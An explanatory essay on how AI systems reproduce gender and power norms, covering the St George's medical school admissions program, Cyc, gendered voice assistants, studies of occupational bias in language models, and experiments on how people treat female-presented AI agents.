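# How AI systems reproduce gender and power norms, by design and by accident

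## What it means for a system to carry gender and power norms

Gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is the tendency of some computer systems to portray or treat men and women differently, usually in ways already common in the surrounding society. In 2024, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, reported that Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara, had asked a generative AI system (one that produces new text or images on request) for a story about a doctor and a nurse. The system made the doctor male and the nurse female, and further prompts produced similar results.

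This subject covers systems from the hand-written programs of the 1970s to the language and image models of 2026, including software that screens job applicants, sets credit limits and classifies faces. In some of these systems, someone deliberately built in assumptions about men and women. Others reproduce assumptions found in past human decisions, and many absorbed them from large collections of text or pictures without their makers intending or foreseeing it. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms from sociology, psychology and computer science.

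### Norms and stereotypes

A gender norm is a shared expectation about what men or women are like or ought to do. Cislaghi and Heise (2019), in *Gender norms and social norms*, emphasize the "ought" by defining gender norms as rules for what a group or society considers acceptable behavior for each sex. They say these norms exist both in people's minds and in institutions. Their examples include the promotion rules of a government department and a television station's definition of news, both taken from the sociologists Connell and Pearse. A program that ranks job applicants is a similar kind of rule. A system carries a norm if its outputs follow the norm's pattern, even if the system has no opinion about women.

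A power norm is a shared expectation about who leads, who decides, whom others obey and who assists. Many gender norms rank people, but some don't, such as the expectation that men do not wear skirts. According to *Making room for manoeuvre*, a study of gender norms in farming communities, people across much of the world associate men with authority and women with submissive roles. In survey data from the United Nations Development Programme's *A Decade of Stagnation* (2023), half of people worldwide believe that men make better political leaders than women, and more than 40% believe that men make better business executives.

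Stereotypes are beliefs about what the members of a group are like, held too generally and too rigidly. *Mapping gender stereotypes* describes the traditional stereotypes of men as "agentic" (assertive, competent and focused on goals) and women as "communal" (warm and concerned with relationships). Not everyone holds all of these beliefs. In the survey behind *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, respondents of both sexes saw men in general as more assertive, but female respondents did not see other women as less competent in leadership than men. So human writing does not contain one agreed view of the sexes, and it matters whose writing a system learns from.

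### Written rules and learned patterns

In a hand-written program, a programmer writes each rule, and anyone with the code can look it up. For a trained model, engineers choose the data and the task, and a training procedure then adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the data well. The finished model can prefer men even though no line of code contains that rule. In pretraining, the first of two main phases for language models, the model learns to predict a large body of text. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) describes a version in which the procedure hides random words and the model has to guess them. Most chatbots' models learn to predict the next word instead. If "he" follows "the engineer said" more often than "she" does in that text, the model is correct to give "he"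 a higher probability. The second phase, post-training, uses chosen examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves.

Consumer lenders have used both kinds of program. Smith and Rustagi (2021) write in *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist*, an article for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR), that early lenders used an applicant's sex and marital status to judge creditworthiness. Lenders later moved to measures that looked more neutral, but by then women had shorter financial histories and lower credit limits. A model trained on those past limits will reproduce the gap, even though nobody programmed it to.

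The early lenders' bias was deliberate because someone knowingly specified different treatment for different groups. The model's bias is unanticipated if its makers neither specified nor foresaw it. *Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the OECD's international catalogue of AI tools, describes AI bias as "unintentional", which would exclude the early lenders' bias. Other schemes sort bias by its source, as Friedman and Nissenbaum did in 1996 and as NIST, the US standards institute, does with its categories of systemic, statistical and human bias.

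A developer who knows the training data are skewed and goes ahead anyway is an awkward case between design and accident, because the developer foresaw the bias but didn't specify it. Carmo (2026), in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, quotes Jayathma Wickramanayake, UN Women's lead on digital technologies, who calls gender bias in AI "a choice that we make over and over". That seems fair for patterns that researchers have been publishing for a decade, but less fair to the first people who ran into them. Once a system's makers have read about a bias, they can anticipate it, even if the software hasn't changed.

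### Two kinds of harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and sorted them by the harm each addressed. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

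Smith gives an example of the first kind from her own life. In 2019 she and her husband applied for the same credit card. She had a slightly better credit score and the same income, expenses and debt, but the company set her limit at almost half of his. The good at stake was the amount she could borrow, though one couple's experience cannot show whether or how the lender's software used her sex.

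An example of the second kind is a study of children's stories described in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Researchers at the University of Washington gave six language models the opening of a story in which an animal says that it must go to the river, the farm, the kitchen or the store. They collected 23,800 continuations. The animal had no gender or a neutral one in 57% of them, was male in 41%, and was female in 2%. The harm, if one accepts that it is one, is that children hear story after story with almost no female animals, rather than that anyone loses a loan or a job. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that female characters disappeared because AI companies steer their models towards neutral wording to avoid bias. This remains a hypothesis because outsiders cannot inspect most of these models.

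Researchers often cite allocative harm to justify work that examines representational harm. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Typically, researchers found a stereotype in language software and then imagined what it might do in a résumé filter. Blodgett and colleagues would rather have researchers treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, which would also let them avoid basing their argument on an effect they have not measured.

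### One occupation, four models

Any claim that an output is skewed needs a standard for comparison. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in some occupation, and four models each write a thousand stories about a worker in it.

| Model | Stories in which the worker is a woman | Against labour statistics (30%) | Against equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Biased: 20 points too low | Biased: 40 points too low |
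| B | 30% | Not biased | Biased: 20 points too low |
| C | 50% | Biased: 20 points too high | Not biased |
| D | 60% | Biased: 30 points too high | Biased: 10 points too high |

Model A has too few women by either standard, and Model D has too many. Models B and C each meet a different standard and miss the other by 20 points, so which one a critic calls unbiased depends on the standard the critic uses. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the two standards reflect different ideas of what the stories should be like.

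Touileb and colleagues ran this comparison on ten real models. They filled sentence templates with gendered words and with occupations from the official statistics of France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and recorded which gender each model gave the higher probability. Their "normative" score is the share of occupations for which a model was balanced, giving each gender between 45% and 55%. The models scored between 0 and about 19%. Their "descriptive" score is the share of occupations for which a model matched the official statistics on whether the occupation is mostly female, mostly male or balanced. The same models scored between 34% and 49% on this measure.

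Even the descriptive score needs careful interpretation. It sorts occupations into three broad classes, so Model A's 10% and Model B's 30% would both pass as "mostly male". The larger of two RoBERTa models, tested on British occupations, scored 35% entirely from jobs in which women are the majority. It got no male-dominated job right and rated none as balanced. A model that leaned female for every job on the list would be expected to produce the same result.

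A percentage over many stories can also hide how little variety there is within each job, because all-male and all-female occupations could average out to a reasonable total. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) audited the worker profiles that four models wrote for 41 occupations. Two of the models, DeepSeek and Mistral, typically gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, most of the invented workers had the gender that is in the minority in that occupation in the US workforce.

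Neither yardstick is enough to predict how a model will treat a particular woman. Suppose an employer uses Model B to score applications. Anna can't infer from the 30% share of women among the model's fictional workers whether it will rate her application as highly as the same application from Anders. Checking this requires a paired test, which changes only the name or the gender in an otherwise identical case and compares the results. Model A might pass this test, and Model C might fail it.

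### Whether a model should mirror the world

There is a reasonable case for using labour statistics as the standard of comparison. After researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that an advertisement for a high-paying executive coaching service had reached men nearly six times as often as women, Laxton and Castro (2015) argued that there were many possible explanations, none of which required a sexist algorithm. In their view, the software reflected real behaviour in an unequal society, and society was what needed fixing. A model that made every occupation half female would also mislead anyone who wanted to know the current situation. Touileb and colleagues similarly defend the census as a reliable point of comparison for a world that contains disparities, though they want researchers to report both scores.

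The argument works better as an explanation of where a skew comes from than as a reason for a system to pass it on. A woman who never sees the advertisement misses the opportunity whatever the cause, and in the credit example, low limits in the past become the reason for setting low limits in the future.

It also assumes that models mirror the world, and the evidence for that is mixed. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, collected 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a" from GPT-2, an early text generator. After rescaling the results to match the make-up of the US workforce, they found that GPT-2 reflected the real skew for most occupations and was closer to parity where it differed. Yet eight jobs made up half of its completions for women, against sixteen for men. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, found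 that models' choices matched people's beliefs about which jobs are male or female more closely than they matched labour statistics. Such models mirror opinion about the workforce rather than the workforce itself, and defending that requires a different argument. The assumption also doesn't apply to fictional characters such as talking bears, because there are no statistics about them to mirror.

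Kirk and colleagues left open whether language models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them. Blodgett and colleagues would say that nobody can answer this in general. They argue that calling a system biased means judging some behaviour good and other behaviour harmful, so researchers should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. About a third of the papers in their survey had no apparent ethical motivation and were often about accuracy.

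Their demand helps clarify the invented example. If a school uses Model B to write reading material, a critic can name the harm as stereotyping and the people harmed as girls who might have wanted the job. If a ministry uses Model C to simulate the workforce, the harm is that the simulation hides a real shortage of women, and the people harmed are the women a recruitment scheme might have reached. A critic of the school's use and a critic of the ministry's would apply opposite standards, and both could be right.

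### The claim that 44% of AI systems are biased

Public discussion of the subject repeatedly cites a study of 133 AI systems that found gender bias in 44% of them. UN Women's June 2026 statement, *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, opens with this finding. Carmo, writing for UN News, cites the figure as evidence that the problem is widespread. Donzel (2026), in *44% of AIs contain gender bias*, attributes it to a "recent study", while Business Standard's *AI's Missing Inclusivity* (2026) instead attributes it to a UN Women study of 133 generative AI systems.

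The figure comes from a 2021 SSIR article by Smith and Rustagi, who worked at the Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. However, the article reports on "around 133 biased systems" from 1988 onwards, of which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. Each system was on the list because somebody had already found it to be biased in some way, so the 133 were not a sample of AI systems in general. The centre describes its public tracker, *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, as a collection of "examples of documented bias" and invites readers to send in more.

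The article's numbers have smaller problems. It gives 59 out of 133 as 44.2%, but the correct figure is 44.4%. It also divides the 59 systems by type of harm and reports, for instance, that 61.5% of them allocated resources or opportunities unfairly, but no whole number out of 59 gives 61.5%. All six percentages in that breakdown fit a total of 117, so they probably come from a different count.

The figure means that somewhat more than two in five of the biased systems the centre had gathered by 2021 were biased by gender. It doesn't measure how common gender bias is among AI systems, because the centre counted only systems in which someone had found bias. If the list also included a thousand systems with no known bias, the same 59 cases would make up about 5% of it. The figure is also no guide to the chatbots of 2026, since Smith and Rustagi published it a year and a half before ChatGPT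 came out.

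## 1979 to 1998: norms written into programs by people

The Berkeley list of biased systems begins in 1988. That February, the Commission for Racial Equality, the British body responsible for the law against racial discrimination, published its findings on a program that had chosen which applicants a London medical school would interview. Anyone who read the program's hand-written rules could have seen how it treated women, but for years hardly anyone read them.

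### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began work on the program in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year, and the assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone. About 70% of the applicants they interviewed received an offer, so most rejections happened before the interview. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that a program would be fairer than a panel because it would apply the same rules to everyone.

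He studied how he and his colleagues graded applications, wrote rules to imitate that grading, and kept adjusting the rules. Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, puts the program's correlation with the panel's gradings at 90–95% by 1979. That year the school had both the program and the assessors grade its applicants. By 1982 the program did all the first screening.

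The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, applicants lost 15 points for having a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman.

Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, describes seeing the effect himself in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He passed the office of an administrator, William Evans, who was entering applications, and asked him to make the applicant on the screen a white man. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 when Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, and the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point gap matches the 15 points for the name plus the three for sex. Collier's improvised test changed sex and race together, so the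 two scores could not show how much each counted, but Evans told him that race counted for much more.

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article in *Times Higher Education*, describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year, which leaves out white women. Either way, a difference of three points would have mattered only to women close to the cut-off.

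Evans had raised the problem inside the school in 1984. His manager told him to keep it confidential. One reason, according to an internal memo that Collier quotes, was that Collier might hear of it. After seeing the scores, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality and sent a copy to the Equal Opportunities Commission, which dealt with sex discrimination. The race commission took up the case. Colleagues ostracised Collier and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship, though he eventually got one, along with a public apology.

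The commission found against the school but did not serve the formal notice that the law allowed. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission also recommended that staff at other schools who use such a program find out what it contains, and that no single person control a stage of selection.

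The make-up of the student body had helped to hide the bias, because about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge explains that 37% of the non-Caucasian students and 11% of the Caucasian students had entered through clearing, the late round when universities fill their remaining places. Many had got in on their exam grades after missing out in the first round.

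The minister's answer in Hansard has a similar weakness on women. The minister said that the education secretary had no general evidence of discrimination against them, and that they made up almost half of enrolments in higher education. Readers can't interpret that share without also knowing how many women had applied and with what grades.

### Whether copying the staff was deliberate bias

Franglen aimed to copy the staff, and Lowry and Macpherson accepted that the program reflected the school's existing bias and added none. The 90–95% match is weaker support for this than it looks. IEEE Spectrum describes it as how often the program and the panel agreed. If so, they disagreed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview. The panel might have interviewed some of those 60, and the program could have been harsher or more lenient towards women than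 the panel was.

Even if the program copied past admissions decisions perfectly, its bias could be deliberate, because someone had to write the weight for sex into it. IEEE Spectrum reports that when internal reviewers noticed rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. When Collier confronted him in 1986, he replied, as Collier remembered it 34 years later, "It used to be worse". That reply shows he knew whom the rules disadvantaged. On these accounts, the bias was deliberate by the mid-1980s at the latest, in the same sense as the early lenders' use of sex and marital status, even though Franglen wanted to save work rather than keep women out.

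What the school as a whole knew is harder to establish. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Younge reports that the school said it had no idea the program included race and that the reviews had never raised the point. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what was in the program and those who did had failed to report the bias. That seems unfair to Evans, who had at least told his manager.

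None of these accounts explains why the panel had marked women down. Lowry and Macpherson suggested that selectors in general might do so because women were more likely to want time off for their families. They called this unpopular but valid, and argued that the health service should respond with childcare instead of refusing to appoint women. The norm that a woman doctor's family will come before her work may well have been behind the three points, and it also appears in the editorial that condemned the program.

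### Software for boys, girls and "students"

The program at St George's could penalise applicants for their sex only if it had their sex as an input. Designers can also favour one sex without mentioning sex. In *Sex Bias in Educational Software*, Huff and Cooper (1987) asked 43 educators with programming experience to design educational software. Some had to design it for boys, some for girls, and some for "students". Huff and Cooper could classify the programs for girls as "learning tools", while the programs for boys and for "students" were most like games.

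Huff later turned the study into a classroom exercise. His notes for teachers, *Discovering Embedded Values in Software* (1999), list the features that tend to distinguish the designs. Programs for boys and for students are likely to have violent themes, use competition to motivate and require hand-eye coordination. Programs for girls are likely to teach more directly and to let the user control things such as the level.

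The designers who wrote for "students" were not told to think about sex, yet they produced much the same programs as those who wrote for boys. They can't defend the result as catering to what one sex is supposed to like, as designers writing for girls might. Huff and Cooper attribute the differences between programs to what designers expected of their users, and the obvious reading is that those writing for "students" pictured a boy. Most of the designers were women, according to Huff's notes, so men designing for themselves cannot be the explanation.

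The groups were small, with about 14 designers each if Huff and Cooper divided them equally. Huff reports that the effect is also robust in the classroom. But a difference between designs does not measure how much such software put girls off computers, the question Huff and Cooper started from.

### Where a bias comes from and who knew about it

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a general definition of bias in computer systems. As Simon, Wong and Rieder summarise it in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, by denying them a good or giving them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A fault that affects people at random is therefore not a bias, nor is a rule that treats groups differently for a good reason. The definition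 fits allocative harm, such as a lost place at medical school, better than representational harm.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias exists in society, or in someone with influence over the design, before the system is built. The weights at St George's and the games for "students" are examples. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought such bias mostly enters a system without conscious effort.

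Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, or from forcing something human into a form that a computer can handle. Suppose a personnel program can store only one unbroken period of employment per person. A woman who left for three years to raise a child and then returned will appear as a newcomer, though nobody meant to rank mothers lower.

Emergent bias appears only once a program is in use, when social values have changed since it was designed or its users are not the people its designers expected. Suppose a programmer writes a shooting game to teach fractions at a boys' school. If a mixed school buys it and the girls learn less from it, the bias has emerged from the change of users. Simon and colleagues report a complaint that research on machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects the technical and emergent kinds.

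Preexisting bias can be deliberate, such as a rule written to keep women out, or accidental, such as a habit nobody had noticed, so knowing where a bias came from does not show whether anyone intended it. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether someone specified the behaviour and whether that person foresaw its effect on the group.

| | Effect foreseen | Effect not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specified | Early lenders' use of sex; the St George's score once Franglen knew what it did | Games for "students" |
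| Behaviour not specified | A model whose developer knows that the training data are skewed | Amazon's recruiting model, which learned from past résumés to mark women down |

The games for "students" fall between deliberate bias, where the answer to both questions is yes, and unanticipated bias, where both answers are no. Their designers chose every feature and knew they were designing a game, but presumably did not realise they were designing it for boys.

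If Franglen did not know in 1979 how his weights would affect women, the program began in the same category as those games and changed category when he found out. The answers also depend on the person. A staff member who used the scores without looking inside the program had neither specified the weights nor foreseen their effect.

Whether someone specified the behaviour also affects the remedy, because investigators can find a written rule and its author can delete it. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. The commission could point to the 15-point and three-point penalties, whereas a panel that marked women down on impression left no such evidence.

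### Whose common sense

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat founded in 1984, had a much wider scope than medical admissions. Its engineers set out to give computers common sense by typing in, one at a time, the millions of things that everybody supposedly knows. Expert systems, which hold specialist knowledge of a single field, tended to fail absurdly outside it. In *Constructing Common Sense*, Sherron repeats an example from Lenat and his colleague Guha, in which a program for diagnosing skin diseases was given a description of a rusty old car and concluded that the car had measles.

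The philosopher Alison Adam objected in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) that no single common sense is shared by everyone. At Cyc, the people who decided what counted as common knowledge were mostly middle-class professional men. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) describes one of her examples. Cyc contained the statement that an American driver is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit, and the engineers had labelled this as knowledge rather than belief. Adam replied that the chance of a ticket may also depend on the driver's gender, age, race and type of car.

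She made a related objection to Soar, a program that Allen Newell based on studies of how people solve problems. The subjects were all young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology.

Adam also proposed a legal expert system that would show an injured person similar past cases and let them decide whether to go ahead, whereas systems of the time usually predicted whether a case would succeed. She had in mind women whose confidence the legal system had undermined.

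Adam's argument is a convincing account of how a norm could get into a knowledge base, and it resembles what happened when Huff and Cooper's designers heard the word "students". The speeding example supports it less well. The statement is only that a ticket is unlikely, which could be true of every driver even if some run several times the risk of others. To refute that statement, Adam would have needed a group of drivers for whom a ticket was likely. Cyc's builders had also been fairly open about whose view they were recording, describing it as "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

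Sherron, writing in 2000, shared much of Adam's worry. Cyc drew its inferences in the background, where users would not see its assumptions, and Lenat hoped it would become as common as Microsoft Word. But Sherron says only that Cyc "might very well" hold stereotypes about women, and gives no example. She also points out that Cyc's design offered a way to meet the objection. Its engineers could put the assumptions of different cultures, age groups or periods into separate compartments called microtheories, which could contradict one another, and label each with the person who wrote it. But Cyc did not yet include multiple perspectives.

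*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) later measured bias in two similar collections, ConceptNet and GenericsKB, which are widely used sets of common-sense statements and mostly the work of people. Both contained sweeping positive or negative generalisations about demographic groups and represented groups unequally. Models that drew on ConceptNet had similar faults. Filtering reduced the problem but made the models perform worse.

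This is good evidence for Adam's claim that prejudice can pass as common sense, but not much evidence for her explanation that the fault lay in who the builders were. A more varied group might have written down many of the same prejudices.

### Whether the makers' identity matters

Adam's explanation is an early form of the still common argument that AI systems reflect men's assumptions because men build most of them, and that more varied teams would build fairer ones. Many practitioners agree with the last part. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 software professionals from four AI teams at one company in Brazil and Portugal, who credited diverse teams with noticing biases and bringing empathy to the work. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) likewise named limited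 diversity among developers as a warning sign. These are people's impressions of their own work and don't show how biased the finished systems were.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured the bias directly. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers, 71% of them men, to write programs that predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers had.

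Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions. The first group got skewed training data, described in Columbia Business School's summary as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. The second group got representative data. The third got the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth got both of these and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. They also used the candidates' gender to run a paired test of each program.

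Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mainly from the training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The study found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers who scored low on a test of implicit associations between gender and careers. Giving engineers a reminder improved accuracy, but mostly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who were also given a technical paper reduced bias if they understood it, but most did not follow its advice and ended up with worse programs than those who had received only the reminder.

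Team make-up still mattered in one respect, because two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other. Suppose two programs' predictions for a candidate are each off by ten points. If both are too high, their average is also ten points too high, but if one is too high and the other too low, the average is right. A mixed team can therefore predict better even if no member is less biased than anyone else. This is easy to confuse with a finding about individuals. VentureBeat first presented white men as the worst at reducing bias, and had to correct its headline and article on the study.

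The experiment is strong evidence that women don't write fairer programs simply because they are women, though it included only about 116 women and could have missed a small difference. It is weaker evidence about who should be on a team when the team decides what to build, because Cowgill and colleagues had already chosen the problem, the data and the quantity to predict. In Huff and Cooper's study, the norm entered at that earlier stage, when someone decided that software for students should be a game, even though most of the designers were women.

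*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on this stage. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues had 27 pairs of software engineering students prioritize 24 proposed requirements for a bank's lending system, some of them unfair. The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member rejected unfair requirements more consistently and made fewer fairness mistakes than the other 14.

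But the comparison concerns sexual orientation rather than gender. Magalhães and colleagues chose this characteristic only after the task, because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. The students were volunteers, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result makes it a little more plausible that a team's membership affects which requirements it accepts, but it does not show that adding women would have the same effect.

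Knowledge of discrimination may matter more than identity in detecting it. Collier, who described himself as part of the school's "white tribe", had worked on discrimination for years, and when he saw the program running he knew which two entries to change.

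## 2011 to 2026: assistants given a gender

Every user hears the gender of a voice assistant, a program that answers spoken requests aloud, whereas few people read the code that penalised women at St George's. Apple launched Siri on the iPhone in 2011 with a woman's voice in the United States and a man's in Britain. Microsoft followed in 2014 with Cortana, named after a female AI character in its Halo video games and voiced in America by the same actress. Amazon gave Alexa a woman's name and voice later that year. Google Assistant, launched in 2016, had no human name but offered only a female voice until 2017.

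### Why the companies chose women's voices

Microsoft told The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that it wanted a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant and had decided that a female voice suited this best. Amazon told the newspaper that it had tried several voices and found that customers preferred Alexa's. Google said it chose a female voice because its speech software at the time produced better female voices than male ones. Apple has said less about its choice, but it gave the British Siri a man's voice, which suggests that it did not think a woman's voice was best everywhere.

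The choice had some academic support. Clifford Nass, who studied people's reactions to computers at Stanford University, told CNN in 2011 that it was easier to find a female voice that everyone likes than a male one. But in an earlier experiment, which he published with Youngme Moon and Nancy Green in 1997, students rated a computer tutor with a male voice as more informative about computers, and one with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships. So people's preferences depended on what the machine was for. Customers may like a woman's voice in a helper because they already expect helpers to be women, and a company that follows their preference builds that expectation into its product.

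The companies clearly specified the voices, but it is less clear whether they foresaw that people would hear a portrayal of women as servants. Microsoft evidently knew that listeners associate female voices with support and used that association, but it may well have seen this simply as good design.

### How assistants answered insults

The best-known criticism of these choices is *I'd blush if I could* (West, Kraut and Ei Chew, 2019), a report for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. When the news site Quartz tested several assistants with the same insult in 2017, Alexa thanked the user for the feedback, and Google's assistant apologised for not understanding.

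Such remarks were common. *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*, in the design magazine Dezeen, gives a conservative estimate that 5% of all interactions with assistants were sexually explicit. It also reports that Apple changed Siri's reply after the Quartz investigation. By April 2019, the reply was "I don't know how to respond to that", according to EQUALS (2019), the coalition that worked with UNESCO on the report. Later that year, The Guardian found a firmer reply in which Siri refused to respond. By then, Amazon had given Alexa similar refusals for sexually explicit remarks.

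In its new replies, Siri no longer flirted with people who insulted it, so EQUALS was too harsh in arguing that Siri's submissiveness in the face of abuse had not changed since 2011. But "I don't know how to respond" presents an insult as a failure of the software, as if Siri should apologise for it. The refusal is better in this respect.

A company's writers composed these replies and could quickly replace them, unlike a prejudice learned from data. That makes the replies a clear case of specified behaviour, though a writer who meant "I'd blush if I could" as a joke may not have foreseen how it would sound as a standard answer to abuse.

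According to *Are robots sexist?* from UN News, the UNESCO report attributes the assistants' design to the near absence of women from the technical teams. This is plausible for the jokes, which a woman on the team might have objected to. It explains the voices less well, because the companies had a commercial reason to choose them whoever was on the team, and because most of the designers who made games for "students" in Huff and Cooper's experiment were women.

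The UNESCO report recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default. Apple did so for English-speaking users in 2021, when it began asking people to choose a voice during set-up. Google had already started assigning new users in several countries one of two voices at random, and labelling its voices by colour instead of sex. Amazon added a male-sounding voice in 2021 but kept the female one as the default. Microsoft withdrew its Cortana app in 2023.

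### People treat male and female machines differently

West and colleagues worried that people who give orders to a female assistant all day will come to expect the same service from women. For that to happen, people would have to respond to the assistant's gender, and the habit would then have to carry over to women. A fair amount of evidence supports the first condition.

Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and colleagues in Zurich and at SKEMA Business School published an experiment on gendered AI assistants in 2026. In *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay*, Kitson (2026) reports that 189 office workers put on virtual reality headsets and brainstormed about workplace problems with a series of AI assistants, which appeared as a text chatbot, a robot or a human figure. The human figure was either Johan, with a male voice, in jeans and a T-shirt, or Johanna, with a female voice,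 in a skirt. Both ran on the same OpenAI language model. After each task, the participants divided up to four Swiss francs of real money between themselves and the assistant.

Participants gave Johan 2.96 francs on average and Johanna 2.54, or 14% less. Men and women both gave Johanna less. Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, puts the difference at 10.25%, and Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) also uses the lower figure, which is probably the difference as a share of the four francs available.

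The researchers told participants that the money would fund the AI's development, so "pay" is a loose word for it. This may also explain why people were generous enough to give even Johanna more than 60%. Still, the same model was behind both figures, so the difference is hard to attribute to the quality of the work.

Johanna may have received less money than Johan for reasons other than gender. The experiment had only one figure of each sex, so the name, voice, body and clothes all changed together, and participants may have disliked something else about Johanna. They also rated her as less human-like than Johan, although the two had scored about the same in a pilot study. Since the human figures received more money than the chatbot and the robot, Johanna may have received less because she seemed less human. Hausfeld and colleagues say they cannot separate this explanation from gender. Kitson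 doubts that the two are separate, because other research has found that people sometimes see women as less than fully human.

In interviews, 30 of 34 participants said that an assistant's gender would make no difference to how they trusted or rewarded it. The researchers call this a "metacognitive blind spot", meaning that people believe in fairness but fail to notice when they depart from it. A simpler reason may be that no participant met both the male and the female assistant, so nobody could notice treating one worse than the other. *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 93 people worked with Johan and 96 others with Johanna. The bias appears only when the averages of the two groups are compared.

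Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found a related pattern using only labels. Their 402 participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose the players each get three francs if both cooperate and one franc if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets five francs and the cooperator gets nothing. A player might then defect either to exploit a partner who will probably cooperate or to protect themselves against one who will probably defect.

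Each partner was labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Participants tended to exploit AI partners labelled female and to distrust those labelled male, much as people do with women and men. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), a summary from LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, reports that participants exploited female-labelled partners even more when they were AI than when they were human. The introduction to the original paper, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, mentions human-like features as a suggested way to make people cooperate more with AI. The findings make this awkward for designers, because gender is one of the most obvious human-like features to add.

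But the effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people took part in a text-only test in which an AI manager chose the best player, who received a small bonus. The researchers described the manager as male, female or without a gender, and asked participants to rate qualities including its fairness, trustworthiness, competence and leadership. The manager's gender made no significant difference to any of the ratings. They depended most on whether the manager had picked the participant.

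This sample was six times as large as Hausfeld's, so the result deserves weight. The two results may differ because the manager had no face or voice, though neither did the partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People may also find it easier to rate fairly than to give up money. The evidence so far indicates that people sometimes treat a machine worse because it seems female, and that how often they do so depends on the situation and on what researchers measure.

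### Whether the habit carries over to women

The second part of UNESCO's claim has much less support. The participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma most likely applied to machines the habits they had formed with people. UNESCO's argument holds only if habits formed with machines also affect how people treat each other.

West and colleagues propose that the more often people hear a woman's voice taking orders, the more strongly they associate women with assistants. The hypothesis is reasonable, since a person who asks a speaker for the weather, the news and a timer every day will hear that voice thousands of times in a few years. But many users also have female managers, doctors and teachers, who may influence the association at least as much.

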